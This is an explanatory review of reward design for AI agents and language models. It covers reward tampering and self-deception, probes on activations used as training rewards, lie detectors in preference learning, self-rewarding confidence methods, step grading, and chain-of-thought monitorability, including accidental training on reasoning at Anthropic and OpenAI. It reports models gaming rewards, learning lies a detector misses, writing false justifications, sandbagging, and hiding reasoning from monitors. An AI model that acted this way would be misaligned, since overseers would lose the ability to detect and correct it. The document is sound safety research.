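*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a related ambiguity for agents that must learn what their reward depends on. An agent might think its reward could be either the number someone types at a keyboard or how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to test which is right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges each plan by the lowest reward predicted by any model it finds plausible, so it sees little value in an experiment that would leave the operators dissatisfied.

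A designer could apply the same caution when reading the agent's beliefs, by giving it the lowest reward that any plausible reading implies. In the grid, the honest agent would then get 1, since both readings give 1, and the tampering agent would get 0, the lower of 0 and 4. This would remove the gain from tampering, as long as the designer had considered the correct reading.

### Utilities that ignore the sensors

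Everitt and Hutter give a precise condition under which a utility on states offers no reward for self-deception. They divide each state s into an inner state š, which describes the world, and a delusion d, which describes what the agent's sensors do to the reward signal. For a chess program, š includes the board and d might be a modification that always reports a win. The condition is that the utility depends on š alone. The value of an action a is then

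V(a) = Σ P(š | a) × u(š), summed over all inner states š.

The delusion d no longer appears in the formula, so an agent can't gain by changing d alone. It would have to reach a better position on the board.

The condition is necessary because a utility on states can also reward delusion. If the utility of a state is the number that the sensor reports in that state, then the best states are those in which the sensor reports the maximum. This utility is defined on the state of the world, but it depends only on the agent's own sensor.

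The result still holds approximately if the delusion makes only a small difference to the utility. For example, if a delusion can never change the utility by more than 0.05, the agent would give up at most 0.05 of real value to deceive itself. Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest building such utilities by adding up the value of many small parts of the state, assuming the delusion affects only a few of them.

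Everitt and Hutter present their result as a simple formal version of Hibbard's argument. They report in a footnote that Hibbard objected in a private communication that his model-based utility functions are different in spirit, and they reply that a similar argument seems to apply to both. One difference is that they start from a state already divided into world and delusion, whereas Hibbard's agent has to learn its model first, and the designer then has to find the relevant part. Hibbard's formula also lets the utility depend on observations and actions as well as on the model's internal states. Everitt and Hutter's condition is therefore useful for testing whether a proposed utility is safe, but it doesn't give a designer a way to find š inside a learned model.

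Everitt and Hutter's main proposal, value reinforcement learning, avoids this search. The agent is unsure which utility function is true and treats the reward it sees as evidence. In one example, a chess program assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and probability 1/3 to losing being worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. Without a constraint, the program would lose on purpose, set its sensor to report 1, and take that report as proof that losing is good.

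To prevent this, the agent may take only actions for which its prediction of the sensor's report matches its prediction of an untampered reward. The altered sensor is certain to report 1, but an untampered reward for losing would be 1 with a probability of only 1/3, so the action is forbidden. Losing without altering the sensor has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

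The designer needs only the agent's probabilities and doesn't have to find the sensor in the agent's internal representation. In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states without delusion. But the theory covers only an agent that takes a single action, and it requires the two predictions to agree in every state where nobody has altered the sensor.

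### Could the agent tamper with its own beliefs?

If beliefs determine the reward, an agent might try to change its beliefs instead of the world. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would let people believe that their lives were perfect.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner has knocked over a cup of coffee and now gives the floor a 10 per cent chance of being clean. If it mopped the floor, it would then be 90 per cent sure the floor was clean. If it instead deleted its memory of the spill and faced a white wall, it would be 95 per cent sure. If the vacuum cleaner scores each plan by what it will believe afterwards, it deletes the memory. If it scores each plan by how likely it now thinks the floor is to end up clean, mopping gets 0.9 and deleting the memory gets 0.1.

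The paper's agents score plans in the second way, so the paper concludes that they have no incentive to tamper with their beliefs. In the 2021 version, the reward does depend on future belief states, but only on those that the agent's current model would form. The earlier version also includes a causal diagram in which the agent can alter its own memory. Every path from the memory to a later reward runs through one of the agent's actions, so the agent's only reason to influence its memory is to make it more informative. The diagram covers many but not all kinds of belief tampering.

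*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already suggested a similar use of prediction, called model lookahead, in which designers reward an agent for the states it anticipates. They could then penalise a plan to replace the reward function before the agent carries it out. In Hibbard's 2012 paper, the agent also judges future policies by its present utility function. Hibbard proves that the agent would not change that function if it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement, the environment can't read or alter its program, and it discounts the future at a constant rate.

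In practice, agents that plan with a learned model often find plans that work only in the model. If the vacuum cleaner's model wrongly predicts that spinning on the spot removes dust, the planner, the part of the program that searches for plans, may choose spinning. The 2019 version reconciles this with its conclusion by distinguishing the planner from the whole agent. The planner can gain by exploiting errors in the model, but the whole agent, which includes the model, acts on what it believes. The paper describes this failure as less dangerous than reward tampering because it usually makes the agent ineffective, while a tampering agent may remain highly capable as it pursues the wrong goal.

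The argument applies to agents that plan with an explicit model. The 2019 version notes that the question may be subtler for agents that learn without one. Such an agent would be rewarded for the beliefs it ended up with. If the robot once lost its memory of a spill by accident and its reward rose, training would make it more likely to lose such memories, even though it had never planned to deceive itself.

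### Histories and beliefs compared

A belief state is a summary of the history, so it can't contain more information than the history. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based reward can. In principle, the designer could write a function that computes the belief state from the history and then assigns the same reward.

The advantage of using beliefs is that the agent has already done this computation. The number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable, but a robot's belief about one floor can be a single number. The belief state also contains everything the agent uses to plan. A history-based reward that checks for visits to the known tape tiles misses any tile the designer has overlooked. A belief-based reward function would still stop rewarding the agent, as long as the agent knew that the new diamonds were fake and the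 function read that belief correctly.

The history is more useful when the task depends on something that no longer affects the agent's predictions. For example, a robot may be meant to deliver coffee only if somebody has ordered it. Once it has delivered a cup, the order may make no difference to anything it will observe, so its belief state may leave the order out, but the history still includes it. Everitt and colleagues leave open which kind of reward is easier to design or train, and whether designers can encourage agents to form transparent beliefs. They suggest that the best reward functions may use both the history and the belief state. For the coffee robot, the history would show whether anyone had ordered coffee, and the belief state would show whether the robot thinks there is really coffee in the cup.

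## Rewarding a language model's internal activations

A belief-based reward works only if the designer can find the relevant belief inside the agent. In a language model, the closest thing to a belief state is its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Activations often carry information about abstract matters, such as whether a statement is true, and some developers now use that information in training.

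### How a probe's reading becomes a reward

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and estimates the probability that a concept applies. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))).

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. To fit a probe for false claims, researchers run the model on claims they know to be true or false, and choose the w and b that best separate the two. If a new claim gives w · h + b = −1, the probe's estimate of the probability p that the claim is false is 0.27, so a reward of 1 − p would be 0.73.

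Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict, before a model had written any of its answer, whether it would solve a problem. The probes needed fewer than 1 per cent of the activations in a layer. Setting the top 1 per cent in one early layer to zero cut a model's score on a set of maths problems from 75.2 to 37.0 per cent, while zeroing the same number at random gave a score of 77.0 per cent. They consider this causal evidence preliminary. They used the probes to estimate confidence and guide searches, but not to train the model.

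### Teaching Gemma to correct its own claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, used probes as the main reward in a full training run (*Features as Rewards*, 2026). They wanted to reduce hallucinations, or false claims presented as fact, in Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, could check Gemma's claims, but running it on every training sample would have been expensive. So they had Gemini label a large dataset and trained four probes to reproduce its labels.

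Gemma generated about 77,000 long answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemini extracted about 5 million checkable claims from these answers and checked each one twice. It labelled 65.5 per cent of the claims as supported and 22.9 per cent as unsupported, and left the rest undecided.

Each step of training then had four stages:

1. The copy of Gemma in training, the student, writes an answer. One probe finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim, and another estimates the probability that each claim is a hallucination. Claims that score at least 0.7 go on to the next stage.
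2. In a separate context, the student decides whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and writes a short continuation that does so.
3. A correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixed the error. For retractions, another probe estimates the probability that the student withdrew the right part of the claim.
4. Training makes the continuations with above-average rewards more likely.

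In principle, the reward is the probe's score multiplied by scores for legibility and substance, with the original Gemma as the judge of both. In practice, an illegible continuation gets −0.2 and a vague one gets 0. A correction that passes these tests gets the probe's probability, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95, or between 0.1 and 0.65 if it is not specific enough.

Retractions are easier to learn than corrections, so they receive a smaller reward. Training subtracts a number λ from the retraction probe's score, applies the same limits and multiplies the result by 0.65. With λ = 0.1, a retraction with a probe score of 0.8 receives 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.46, while a specific correction with the same score receives 0.8. After each step, λ changes by 0.2 × (r − 0.4), where r is the share of retractions.

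After 60 of the 360 training steps, the student properly retracted about half of the correctly flagged claims and fixed fewer than 3 per cent. By the end of training, it retracted 36 per cent and fixed 17 per cent. The original Gemma retracted 13 per cent and fixed 4 per cent.

### Where the 58 per cent comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that their method reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. This figure is for the whole system, in which the probes keep running after training and the student inserts corrections and retractions into its answer as it writes. The table shows the average number of unsupported claims per answer, calculated from their published results.

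| | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained student without insertions | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained student with insertions | 9.6 | 35 |
| After subtracting claims the insertions resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

The largest part of the improvement came from the student making fewer false claims in the rest of the answer once a few corrections had been inserted. The insertions also directly resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer, but they altered 0.9 true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged.

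The 58 per cent reduction also used best-of-32 sampling. The student writes 32 continuations for each flagged claim, and of those with the most common action, the one that the reward probes score highest is kept. With a single continuation, the reduction was only slightly smaller. The original Gemma, with the same probes and insertions but no training, achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent, so roughly half of the benefit did not require reinforcement learning.

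The reward also taught the student to give up true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged, which the reward's designers presumably didn't want. The original Gemma kept 29 to 44 per cent of these claims, depending on the run, but the trained student kept almost none. The reward rules give points for corrections and retractions but nothing for rightly maintaining a claim, so the student gained nothing by keeping one. This did little damage because about 85 per cent of the flags were right.

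Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much.

Without insertions, the student made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it did not reduce its errors simply by claiming less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the student's 50.9 per cent of the time. Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels, so its consistent errors could have gone unnoticed, although the researchers audited some of its verdicts by hand.

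### Which model the probe reads

The training reward did not come from the student's own activations. After the student wrote a correction, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processed the text, and the probes read that copy's activations:

student → text → frozen copy's activations → reward.

Two students that write the same text therefore get the same reward, even if their internal activations differ. In this respect, the design rewards only behaviour, not what the student believes. It resembles an ordinary reward model built from Gemma's activations.

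The frozen copy solves one problem with belief-based rewards. The vacuum cleaner's reward function went wrong when an update reversed the order of the two probabilities in its belief state, but training can't change the frozen copy, so the probe's reading keeps its meaning. The student also gains nothing by changing its activations unless its text changes too. However, it can still be rewarded for text that the probe scores wrongly. If the student learned a fact that the original Gemma lacked, the probe would still score claims about it using the original's knowledge.

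A live reading uses the activations of the model being trained. It can reflect what that model has learned, but training then directly changes the activations that the probe relies on. With either arrangement, a model trained against a detector may learn to satisfy it without having the property the detector is meant to detect.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether their probes still worked on the student. When they chose among the 32 continuations using the student's activations instead of the frozen copy's, the rates of successful corrections and retractions hardly changed. The hallucination probes detected about 62 per cent of false claims in the original model and 61 per cent in the trained student when neither used insertions. Training had never rewarded the student for its own activations, so these checks don't show that the probes would still work if it did.

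### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Other researchers have used live readings of a simpler quantity, the model's confidence in its own output. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, computed it from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. They used no hidden activations. For an answer of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, their measure is:

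self-certainty = −(1 / (n × V)) Σ_i Σ_j log(V × p_ij),

where p_ij is the probability of token j at position i. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. The formula makes no reference to the right answer.

For each of 7,500 maths problems, the model wrote seven solutions, and training reinforced those with above-average self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues compared this with training that used the same algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), but rewarded correct answers. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model.

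| | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting code output (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Rewarded for self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers for maths and better for code, although all the training problems were mathematical. This is probably because the model was already more confident when it was right, so rewarding confidence also reinforced correct reasoning.

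Zhao and colleagues also compared a live score with one from a frozen copy. After about 100 updates, the model trained on the frozen copy's score learned to inflate it with text unrelated to the question, and its accuracy collapsed. The model trained on the live score remained stable, so freezing the scorer does not alone prevent gaming. Unlike the frozen confidence score, Goodfire's frozen probes relied on labelled examples of good and bad corrections and on separate tests for legibility and substance.

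The live score has a different weakness, which appears with longer training. Suppose the right answer is 48, but a model answers 42 in six attempts out of ten and 48 in the other four. Rewarding the more common answer makes the model answer 42 more often, and the next round of training reinforces the mistake. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports this pattern in models trained on their own majority answers. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply after the majority answers had already started getting less accurate. When the experimenters left out the wrong majority answers, training remained stable.

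According to *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), such rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers. They help while the model's confidence matches its correctness, but all the methods tested there eventually collapsed, whatever the training settings. The paper still considers them useful for adapting a model to particular problems at test time. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the collapse was worse with more training problems and with models that were less certain to begin with. Results also depend on how confidence is measured. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from rewarding low entropy, meaning next-token probabilities concentrated on few options. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, however, a reward of this kind led to collapse, while self-certainty did not.

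Combining several models reduces the problem because they are less likely to make the same confident mistakes. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined rewards from different models and improved on the best self-rewarding method by 6.2 per cent. Their result was within 3.6 per cent of that from training on verified answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, recommends checking a model against outside evidence even when the reward uses none.

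### Lie detectors in preference learning

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether a probe for lies makes a model more honest when its evaluators would otherwise prefer some of its lies. Their dataset contains about 65,000 examples, each with several facts given to a chatbot, a question, a truthful reply and a reply that contradicts the facts. In one example, the chatbot is told that an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

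Cundy and Gleave used 5 per cent of the examples, with true labels, to train a probe to detect lies from the original model's activations. A simulated evaluator then compared the two replies in each remaining example. It scored a truthful reply 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores gave it a 73 per cent chance of choosing an undetected lie over a truthful reply. As in the other frozen readings, the probe read only the original model, and it played no further part in training.

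With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended on the share of lies the detector caught. In one run the detector caught 95 per cent of lies, and 8 per cent of the trained model's replies were lies. In another it caught 57 per cent, and 93 per cent of replies were lies. Models went from mostly lying to mostly honest at a detection rate of around 70 to 75 per cent.

A simple calculation would suggest that a much weaker detector is enough. If the detector catches a share c of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately averages 2(1 − c) − c points per reply. This exceeds the 1 point for telling the truth only when c is below one third. The GRPO models lied even when c was well above one third, because they learned to tell lies that the detector usually missed. Designers therefore can't use a detector's average accuracy before training to predict whether lying will earn more reward than telling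 the truth.

Three conditions favoured honesty:

- **A more sensitive detector.** Cundy and Gleave recommend one that catches over 90 per cent of lies in the setting where developers will use it.
- **Less exploration.** Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, learns from fixed pairs of replies, so the model doesn't get feedback on its own attempts. With realistic detectors, its models lied in under 25 per cent of replies.
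- **A strong pull towards an honest model.** GRPO subtracts a penalty, weighted by a number β, for departing from a reference model. When the detector caught about 70 per cent of lies, raising β brought the deception rate close to zero. With a detector that caught about 90 per cent, β mattered much less.

The models stayed honest partly because training failed to find lies that the detector would miss, even though such lies would have earned more reward. With the same detector, GRPO generally produced more deception when Cundy and Gleave gave it a more accurate reward model. They expect larger reward models to learn about undetected lies from fewer examples, although larger models also tend to allow more accurate detectors. They found no clear trend with size in tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

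The experiment used one dataset and simulated evaluators, and the starting models had already been trained for honesty. It also did not measure how useful the replies were, although usefulness is the main reason for collecting preferences.

### Changing what the reward teaches

Developers can also use probes to find out what a dataset would teach and remove the unwanted part. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about training that maximises a reward r with the same kind of penalty β. If π_0(y | x) is the original probability of reply y to prompt x, the ideal trained model is:

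π*(y | x) ∝ π_0(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β).

Suppose a flattering reply and a plain one are equally helpful and equally likely before training, but evaluators give the flattering reply 1 extra point. With β = 1, training makes the flattering reply e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the plain one, so when the model gives one of the two, it gives the flattering reply 73 per cent of the time. If a probe scores flattery as s, developers can replace the reward r with r − λs. With λ = 1, and s = 1 for the flattering reply and 0 for the plain one, training leaves the two equally likely.

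Bhalla and colleagues describe three other ways to get a similar effect. Developers can steer the model's activations towards flattery during training, so that flattering replies are already likely and the model learns less flattery from the reward. They can add an instruction to flatter to the training prompts and remove it later, a method called inoculation prompting. They can also filter out training data that lead the model to flatter.

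To test all four interventions, the researchers altered 5 per cent of the training prompts for Llama-3.1-8B so that the preferred replies showed a trait such as overconfidence or formality. This was enough to teach the model each trait. The interventions substantially reduced these traits, though filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for traits that affect a whole reply.

Subtracting a probe's score from the reward has the same weakness as other probe-based rewards, because the model can increase its reward by lowering the score. The other three methods don't base the reward on such a score. Filtering, for example, uses the classifier only before training starts, so the model can't influence the scores, though the classifier can still miss bad examples.

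### Should developers train on internals at all?

In *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), Satya Benson raises the long-standing objection that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually makes it less reliable. Developers want probes to warn them about dangerous models. If they also use the probes to train a model, training might stop the probes from flagging it even though it is still dangerous. Benson leaves open whether Goodfire's methods avoid this problem.

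Goodfire's *Intentional design* argues that the usual way of training is unsafe because developers can predict only the broadest features of the result, and compares a training run to a very expensive lottery ticket. Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards* presents the work on hallucinations as the first concrete demonstration of an alternative, and notes that the probes still worked as monitors after training. In the paper, Prasad and colleagues are more cautious and accept that the student might learn to evade the probe with more optimisation.

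In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says he doesn't know whether using these methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He sees little immediate risk because the methods would be hard to fit into the highly optimised systems that train these models. A commenter on his post questions whether this would be so hard in post-training, when developers shape a model's behaviour. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Benson's post, defends some designs that connect readings of an AI's thoughts to its reward. A later section covers his reasons.

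There is a stronger case for researching this method than for deploying it. Goodfire's result covers one behaviour in one 12-billion-parameter model over 360 steps. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, training with a less sensitive detector produced a mostly deceptive model that the detector would rarely have flagged. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend that developers keep a separate monitor out of training and use it to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used in training. The separate monitor stays independent only if developers don't keep retraining the model until it passes that check.

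## Rewarding written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and people can read this text far more easily than activations. Developers may grade it to improve the model's answers, in which case a grader checks whether each step of a solution is correct. They may also grade it to make the model think acceptable thoughts, for example by penalizing plans to cheat. Sound written steps are enough for the first purpose, but the second also requires the text to reflect how the model actually arrived at its action.

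### Marking each step of a solution

Process supervision trains a model on judgements of its individual steps, whereas outcome supervision uses only the final answer. Suppose a model has to work out what percentage a £16 voucher takes off a £64 coat. It writes:

1. The voucher takes off 16/64 of the price.
2. Cancel the 6 on the top and the bottom, which leaves 1/4.
3. 1/4 is 25 per cent.

The answer is right, but step 2 is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. The same trick would turn 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks and so makes the trick more likely.

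With process supervision, people label the steps of many solutions as right or wrong. Developers then train a process reward model on these labels to predict the probability that each new step is correct, and combine the probabilities into one score for the whole solution. Suppose the model gives the three steps above probabilities of 0.98, 0.05 and 0.97, and gives 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 to the steps of a second solution, which divides the top and bottom by 16 in step 2.

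| | Product | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the 6s | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Divides by 16 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Each rule has a weakness that a model could learn to exploit. Adding ten trivial steps that score 0.99 each would raise the first solution's average to 0.92. The product favours short solutions, because twenty sound steps that score 0.97 each multiply to only 0.54. Using the lowest score avoids both problems, but it gives a solution with five bad steps the same mark as a solution with one.

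In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared supervising the reasoning steps with supervising only the final answer on school maths problems. Both led to about the same share of right answers, and outcome supervision needed fewer labels. But the models reasoned correctly only when people had labelled the steps or a reward model imitated such labels. The researchers improved on the best earlier results, cutting wrong final answers from 16.8 to 12.7 per cent and, among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent.

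Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then collected about 800,000 step labels on solutions to competition maths problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). A model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. The process reward model, trained on the step labels, picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for an outcome reward model and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote. The researchers used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model trains against the step grader and can learn to exploit its mistakes.

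### Step rewards for reasoning models and agents

That worry helped turn some developers away from step rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, but gave them up. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers explained that it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and that a learned step grader led to reward hacking. So they mostly rewarded final answers that a program could check.

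Reliable labels for steps are also hard to get. Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate a step's quality automatically, by having a model continue from that step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. In the voucher example, a model that continues from "1/4" will nearly always reach 25 per cent, so the invalid cancelling gets a nearly perfect score. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that these automatic labels generally produced worse step graders than labels from people or from a language model acting as a judge.

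Graders that reason about a step before they score it need far fewer labels. Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained such a grader with 1 per cent of the labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. It did better on science questions and programming than conventional step graders trained on the full set.

An agent's step is usually an action, and its value depends on what happens next. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) estimated this value from how often the agent later succeeded. With these step rewards, a 3-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4o on simulated household tasks. But these scores are only as good as the test of success. If a clean camera frame counts as success, putting a sticker on the lens gets a high step score. Step scores also didn't stop the ordinary agents in the MONA experiments from learning exploits.

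### Why the text is not the whole computation

A grader can check the steps of a proof without considering what the model was computing when it wrote them, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on that computation. When developers want to reward the thinking itself, the grader can no longer ignore how the model produced the text.

A language model produces each token in a forward pass, in which its layers process the text so far. The new token then joins the text, and the next forward pass reads it too. Written reasoning therefore serves partly as scratch paper, because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it many steps later. But the text doesn't record most of what happens inside each forward pass. A reward for acceptable reasoning follows the path

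computation → reasoning text → reward.

The reward function takes only the agent's written reasoning as input, not the underlying computation, just as the vacuum cleaner's reward function takes only a camera frame and has no direct access to the floor. Here, the agent also writes the observation itself.

Experiments with hints show that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that in 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave hints about the answers to test questions to two models, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases and R1 in 39 per cent. When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications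 for those answers.

However, reasoning that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily misleading. Exame also describes a 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. It makes the weaker claim that if information doesn't appear legibly in the text, the model probably isn't benefiting from written reasoning about it. The model would then have to process that information within single forward passes, which limits how sophisticated its reasoning can be.

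Anthropic supports this with an experiment that replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so it wasn't relying on meaning in the original wording that a human reader would miss. Recent Claude models do gain a little from meaningless filler, such as a counting sequence, in place of reasoning, so they must do some useful computation unrelated to the text. But that computation runs almost entirely in parallel and can't build one step on another.

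Written reasoning is more likely to reveal a long, complicated plan than a simple decision. For example, Anthropic says that subtle sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) may not need much sequential reasoning. Penalising unwanted reasoning can make the text less informative without stopping the unwanted behaviour.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic try to keep written reasoning out of the reward during reinforcement learning, so that they can still read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent is deceiving someone. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups called monitorability fragile and asked developers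 to consider how their decisions would affect it.

Both companies have broken their own rule. Anthropic reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases this code included preference models, which score how good a response looks. The affected episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and technical tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but finds it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason opaquely.

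Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists two earlier mistakes of this kind in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). An earlier error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in under 0.01 per cent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also visible to its graders, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

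Redwood Research thinks someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8 per cent of episodes were affected, the chance of such a sample containing none of them would be about 1 in 4,000. The sample would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of including a case of the smaller error. Redwood Research also suggests an automatic test in which developers change the reasoning in some runs, leave everything else the same and check whether the reward changes.

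The article praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect training on reasoning, ran it on past training runs and found that some of its own graders had seen the reasoning too. These graders were language models that scored transcripts, and their scores helped determine the reward. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI reported that 1.5 per cent of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking were affected. Other released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, were also affected.

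### OpenAI's two tests for harm

To look for harm, OpenAI first compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no clear difference in the rewards they gave. It then checked whether the models had become harder to monitor over the affected stages of training, and found that their monitorability score had stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, which again made no difference to the score, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

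The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper that multiplies two rates:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless behaviour that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of misbehaviour and clears 80 per cent of harmless behaviour scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because its true negative rate is 0.

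Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI that the training probably did little damage. Its reviewer estimates that the tests removed 80 per cent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The tests make a large, obvious effect unlikely, but each could have missed a small one.

In the first test, graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If those two disagreed 3 per cent of the time, OpenAI could easily have missed a further 1 per cent of verdicts that depended on the reasoning. Redwood Research roughly guesses that the whole run contained ten trillion tokens. One per cent of the verdicts on 1.5 per cent of the run would then cover 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more than in nearly all the published research on how quickly such training damages monitorability.

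The second test could miss a change in something that the score doesn't measure. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1 per cent of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only in those trajectories. This would involve 15 trajectories in every million in the whole run. If the model learned to stop mentioning the goal but otherwise reasoned the same way, its monitorability score would not change. A monitor might still catch the model when it tried to do something harmful, but OpenAI would have lost evidence that it had such a goal. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but could not share why. He puts the chance that the training suppressed concerning statements of this kind at about 3 per cent.

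OpenAI ran separate experiments to see how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. In all but one experiment, grading affected more samples than in any of the released models. The properties OpenAI studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this evidence compelling for those properties, but points out that training might change rare statements about goals at a different speed, and suggests further experiments on those statements.

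How reassuring these results are also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication, but some of its claims still rest on evidence it hasn't released. The reviewer writes that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had reported selectively.

### Other ways that reasoning becomes less informative

Training can still put pressure on a model's reasoning when graders cannot see it. Developers often start training a new model on transcripts from older ones, so it may inherit their habits. Anthropic traces Mythos Preview's reasoning back through a series of Claude models to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also used filters with access to the reasoning to select some of the transcripts that Mythos Preview learned to imitate.

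Rewarding the final answer can also affect the reasoning. Mythos Preview sometimes writes reasoning-like text in its replies to users, where graders are supposed to see it. If training makes this text more pleasant to read, the private reasoning may change in the same way. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models reveal considerably less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do. He thinks this kind of spillover is the main cause and that the accidental grading mattered less.

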